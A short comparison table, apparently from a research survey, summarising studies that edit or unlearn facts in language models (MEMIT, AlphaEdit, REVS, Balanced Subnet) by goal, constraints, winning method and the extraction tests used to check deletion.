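| Yang and colleagues | Insert 3,000 facts | One layer or matrix, no cap | MEMIT, AlphaEdit and others | Fine-tuning | Deletion, old answers, neighbouring facts |
| Ashuach and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Delete memorised private strings | Cap on each weight, all layers | MEMIT, REVS | REVS, then fine-tuning | Different prompts for emails and web addresses |
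| Ashuach and colleagues, GPT-J | Delete memorised private strings | Cap on each weight, all layers | MEMIT, REVS | REVS, then MEMIT | Different prompts for emails |
| Sakarvadia and colleagues | Stop recitation of corrupted text | None | Balanced Subnet and others | Fine-tuning on quality, Balanced Subnet on speed | Fine-tuning of large models |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Remove invented authors | Null-space projector | A formula with the same projector | About equal | Extraction from middle layers |
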